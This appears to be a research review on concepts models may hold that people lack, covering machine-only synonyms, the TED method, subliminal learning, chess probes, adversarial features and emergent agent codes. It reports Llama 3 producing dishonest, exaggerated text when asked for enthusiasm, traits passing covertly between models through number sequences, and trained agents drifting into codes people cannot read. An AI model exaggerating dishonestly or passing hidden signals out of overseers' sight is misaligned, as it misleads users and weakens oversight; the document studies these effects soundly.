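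Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that affect models in a way that people would not expect from their meaning. In an informal early experiment, a model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to four.

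The evidence for machine-only synonyms has two weaknesses. Hewitt and colleagues compared "lack" with no extra request, so some of the effect could come from adding any odd adjective. Random adjectives would be a better comparison. Many of the synonyms also seem to come from the starting word. "Precise" is close to "accurate", and "solitary" and "unique" are close to "single". They may therefore partly reflect where the embedding started rather than what it learned in training.

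The behaviours are all familiar. People know what a short answer is, and anyone who learns that "lack" shortens replies can predict its effect next time. People are therefore missing the link between the word and the behaviour rather than a concept.

One new word came closer to a concept that people don't have. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers that were more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer was. People can describe this property but would struggle to recognize it by reading an answer. Using the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for putting five examples in the prompt instead.

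Part of this success came from brevity, since 63% of the answers were also short. But the model had learned more than that. When it got this word together with one for answers containing more numbers, only 4% of the replies were short, yet 24% had the higher probability. With the numbers word alone, the figures were 5% and 10%. (The replies also contained numbers less often with both words, which may explain some of the gain.)

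None of these results establishes a linear axis. Each new word is a single point, and the main experiments do not test whether the changes from ordinary words to their altered versions are parallel. To test this, one could train the same behaviour from 50 different starting words and compute the OCS of the 50 changes. The OCS could be low, since hundreds of perpendicular vectors all made a small Qwen model write code.

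### When "enthusiastic" includes "dishonest"

A model can also use a familiar word more broadly than people do. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces a method called TED to find such cases. It compares the effects different words have on a model's output, then looks for pairs of words that people would not expect to go together.

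To represent the effect of "enthusiastic", TED first has the model write an enthusiastic article. It then takes the same request without the word and calculates which small change to the embedding of one token in the request would most increase the probability of that article. This change is a gradient:

e(w) = average over prompts of ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here x is the plain request, o_w is the output when the word w is added to the request, and the gradient is taken with respect to the embedding of the request's first token. Jones and colleagues averaged the gradients over 100 requests. If two words have gradients with a very high cosine similarity, TED predicts that asking for one will also produce more of the other.

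Jones and colleagues then asked three annotators whether they would expect each effect, and counted a pair as a surprise only if all three found it unexpected. For Llama 3 8B, one surprise was that "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" had similar gradients. When the researchers asked the model for enthusiastic texts, the results were more dishonest than its ordinary ones 97% of the time. Their example is a report on electric cars full of impressive sales figures. Asking the model to make a text "humorous" made it more demeaning every time.

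The gradients helped find these cases. Of the surprising pairs that TED returned for Llama 3 in this kind of test, 23% had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time, compared with none of the pairs that Jones and colleagues chose using only people's expectations.

TED's use of directions does not show that enthusiasm or dishonesty is an axis in the model. A gradient is the direction in which a tiny change would have the greatest effect, and the model need not vary along it in normal use. The confirming tests changed the wording of the request instead of moving an embedding. For Llama 3, Jones and colleagues set the similarity threshold at a cosine of 0.98, choosing the strictest value that still left some pairs. A threshold that high may mean that the gradients share a large common component, much as massive activations make unrelated hidden states look parallel.

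People can also understand the mismatch, since "enthusiastic writing that exaggerates" is a clear description. The model divides up familiar ideas differently than people do, and TED can detect this only between phrases that someone has put on its list.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model acquires a trait from another through text that seems meaningless. For example, researchers give a model a preference for dogs and have it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these sequences acquires the same preference. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the effect occurs between models of the same family. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites later studies that found the effect brittle.

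One explanation is that the unembedding matrix links certain animals to certain numbers. A model with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions can't make all its token vectors perpendicular, so some unrelated tokens will overlap. If a hidden state moves by an amount t along γ(dog), the unembedding vector of "dog", the score of another token b changes by

t · γ(dog)·γ(b)

Suppose γ("dog") and γ(b), the vectors for "dog" and the number b, have the same length and a cosine of 0.1. A shift along γ("dog") that raises the score of "dog" by 10 then raises the score of b by 1, which multiplies the odds of b against an unaffected token by 2.7. A model that favours dogs would therefore write b slightly more often. Training another model to write b more often would push its hidden states towards γ(b), which would raise the score of "dog".

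*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that the signal lies mostly in how often each number occurs. In experiments with small Pythia models, researchers replaced every number in the first model's sequences with a random draw from the numbers that this model tended to write first. This destroyed any pattern in the order, but the sequences still passed on 40–92% of the original effect, depending on the trait and the model. A person could therefore detect the signal by counting numbers, but would not be able to tell from the counts alone that it was about dogs.

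*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests the role of the token vectors more directly. The study gave a model a favourite digit, then trained a second model on its output with that digit left out of the training signal. The second model still acquired the preference. The study then replaced the digit's row in the unembedding matrix with vectors at chosen distances from the digit's neighbours, and these distances determined how much of the preference appeared. Raising the probabilities of the neighbouring tokens was enough to create the preference, even without a first model that had it.

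That is good evidence that overlapping token vectors can carry a preference. But 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours were other numbers, so people would expect the link. It is less clear that the same mechanism explains how a preference for an animal passes through numbers.

In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) examined links between animals and numbers in prompts, without any training. The experiments distinguished four properties that did not reduce to one: whether the model's scores for an animal and a number rise together, whether their unembedding vectors point in similar directions, whether the answer can be read from a hidden state, and whether that hidden state controls the answer. In two Qwen models, scoring a number digit by digit did not reproduce the link found with single number tokens. Averaging the scores per token seemed to restore the link,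 but it disappeared again when Velmurugan controlled for the length of the numbers. Velmurugan concludes that the results limit what token links can explain but don't identify how training passes on a trait.

Even if the explanation is right, it depends only on two token vectors being close, not on an axis. A link between "dog" and some number could also be an accident of fitting many vectors into one space. Such a link would affect the model, and no person could guess it, but it would not represent a concept.

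### Why studies keep finding familiar concepts

The language-model results so far involve mostly familiar concepts that models use or transmit in unfamiliar ways. Either models contain mostly familiar concepts, or the search methods detect mostly familiar ones, as Pierucci and colleagues suspect. They call this a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe.

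The two explanations make different predictions. If the methods are the problem, searches that begin without human categories should find more structures that models use but nobody can describe. AlphaZero's concepts partly support this, since the search for them started from the program's own choices. But the teachability filter would have discarded any concept too foreign for another network to learn from examples.

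Pierucci and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Schut and colleagues. They don't count an idea as a foreign concept if people can understand it once they see it, even if people were unlikely to think of it themselves. Whatever the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero doesn't qualify under this standard, so the experiment is evidence for concepts that people lacked but not for concepts that they cannot acquire.

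No confirmed example meets the stricter standard. Pierucci and colleagues describe several hypothetical kinds. One would make distant words in a text more likely to share a letter. That would be odd, but people could describe it completely. Another would make several apparently unrelated internal states interchangeable, so that swapping one for another left the later computation almost unchanged. Researchers could measure this without knowing what the states had in common.

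Pierucci and colleagues also imagine moving a hidden state gradually from "love" to "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem". Every point in between exists mathematically, but people have no concept for the halfway point. They accept that such a point matters only if it has stable effects on the model. The weekday experiments are a reason for caution, because even the points between Monday and Tuesday seemed to have no meaning in Llama 3.1 8B.

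Under one proposal, a structure counts as a candidate for a concept that machines have and people lack only if it reappears in many contexts, changes the output when researchers intervene on it, and has no stable description. The proposal also includes a recommendation to test the structure's effects on different data from those used to find it. The lack of a stable description is the weakest of these signs, because a blend of readable directions can lack one too.

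### Whether capable learners converge on human concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that machines have few concepts that people lack. As Ronge and colleagues summarize it, language models, and cognitive systems in general, converge on concepts similar to those of people. This is plausible if some divisions of the world are useful to almost any learner. Ronge and colleagues contrast the hypothesis with Bereska and Gavves's view that there is no principled reason for a model's features to be interpretable, and that they may become less so as models grow.

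AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that machines and people converge on the same concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although it trained without human games or any reward for playing like a person. A method that used no labels also found several factors that people could interpret. So the same program appears to contain many familiar concepts and some that grandmasters had to learn.

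A later study of a different chess program suggests the opposite. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which they describe as a drift towards "alien representations".

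The drop shows that those concepts became harder to detect, but not that unfamiliar ones replaced them. A network about to choose a move no longer needs everything it worked out about the position, so it may have discarded some of the concepts. Later layers may also represent them in a form that the probes missed, as happened with the first probes of the Othello model.

Language models from different families share some of their geometry, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could agree on a distinction that no person can describe. They mention a model that maps odor molecules and predicts how receptors and brains in distantly related species respond to them. People can smell many of the differences on such a map but often have no words for them, so a representation can match human perception closely and still be hard to describe.

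Ronge and colleagues also cite Freiesleben's (2026) definition of what it means for part of a model to represent a human concept. The part must be active when examples of the concept appear in the input, and changing the part must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. For instance, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from solving problems it could solve before.

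Both conditions require someone to recognize examples of the concept, which is impossible if nobody has the concept. For a candidate axis, the list of word pairs could replace that recognition.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

A similar debate began earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that these changes contain patterns that help to predict what an image shows, although people can't see them. Many researchers had seen adversarial examples as simple errors.

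In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019), researchers altered a whole training set of pictures to change how a classifier labelled them. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the classifier took it for a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, nearly every label looked wrong. A new classifier trained only on these images still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also occurs in real images.

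This doesn't explain all adversarial examples. In a reply the same year, Nakkiran constructed some that fooled a classifier but were useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks trained by methods other than ordinary classification. Some of the patterns may therefore be shortcuts that suit one kind of training, rather than general features of cats and dogs.

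The original experiment is still good evidence that a network can rely on a predictive pattern that people don't see. It did not show that the pattern was a single direction, and it concerned pixels. People created words, unlike pixels, to communicate, so the result is only a weak reason to expect similar patterns in a table of token embeddings.

### When models learn from each other

The pressure towards human concepts should be weaker when models learn to communicate with each other instead of with people. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained together on a shared task invented codes that worked almost perfectly but people could hardly interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with ordinary language drifted away from it once their training rewarded only success at the task. Preventing this required extra constraints on grammar and meaning.

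Agents' internal representations can change along with the code they use to communicate. In one set of communication games, agents came to represent the properties that their messages distinguished more strongly, and partners' representations became more alike. If this happened in large language models, they could develop shared distinctions that help them coordinate but have never been useful to people.

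Researchers could run the same search for parallel differences on a model's token table before and after such training. Any axis that appeared only afterwards, and that other models trained the same way also developed, would be unlikely to come from human text.
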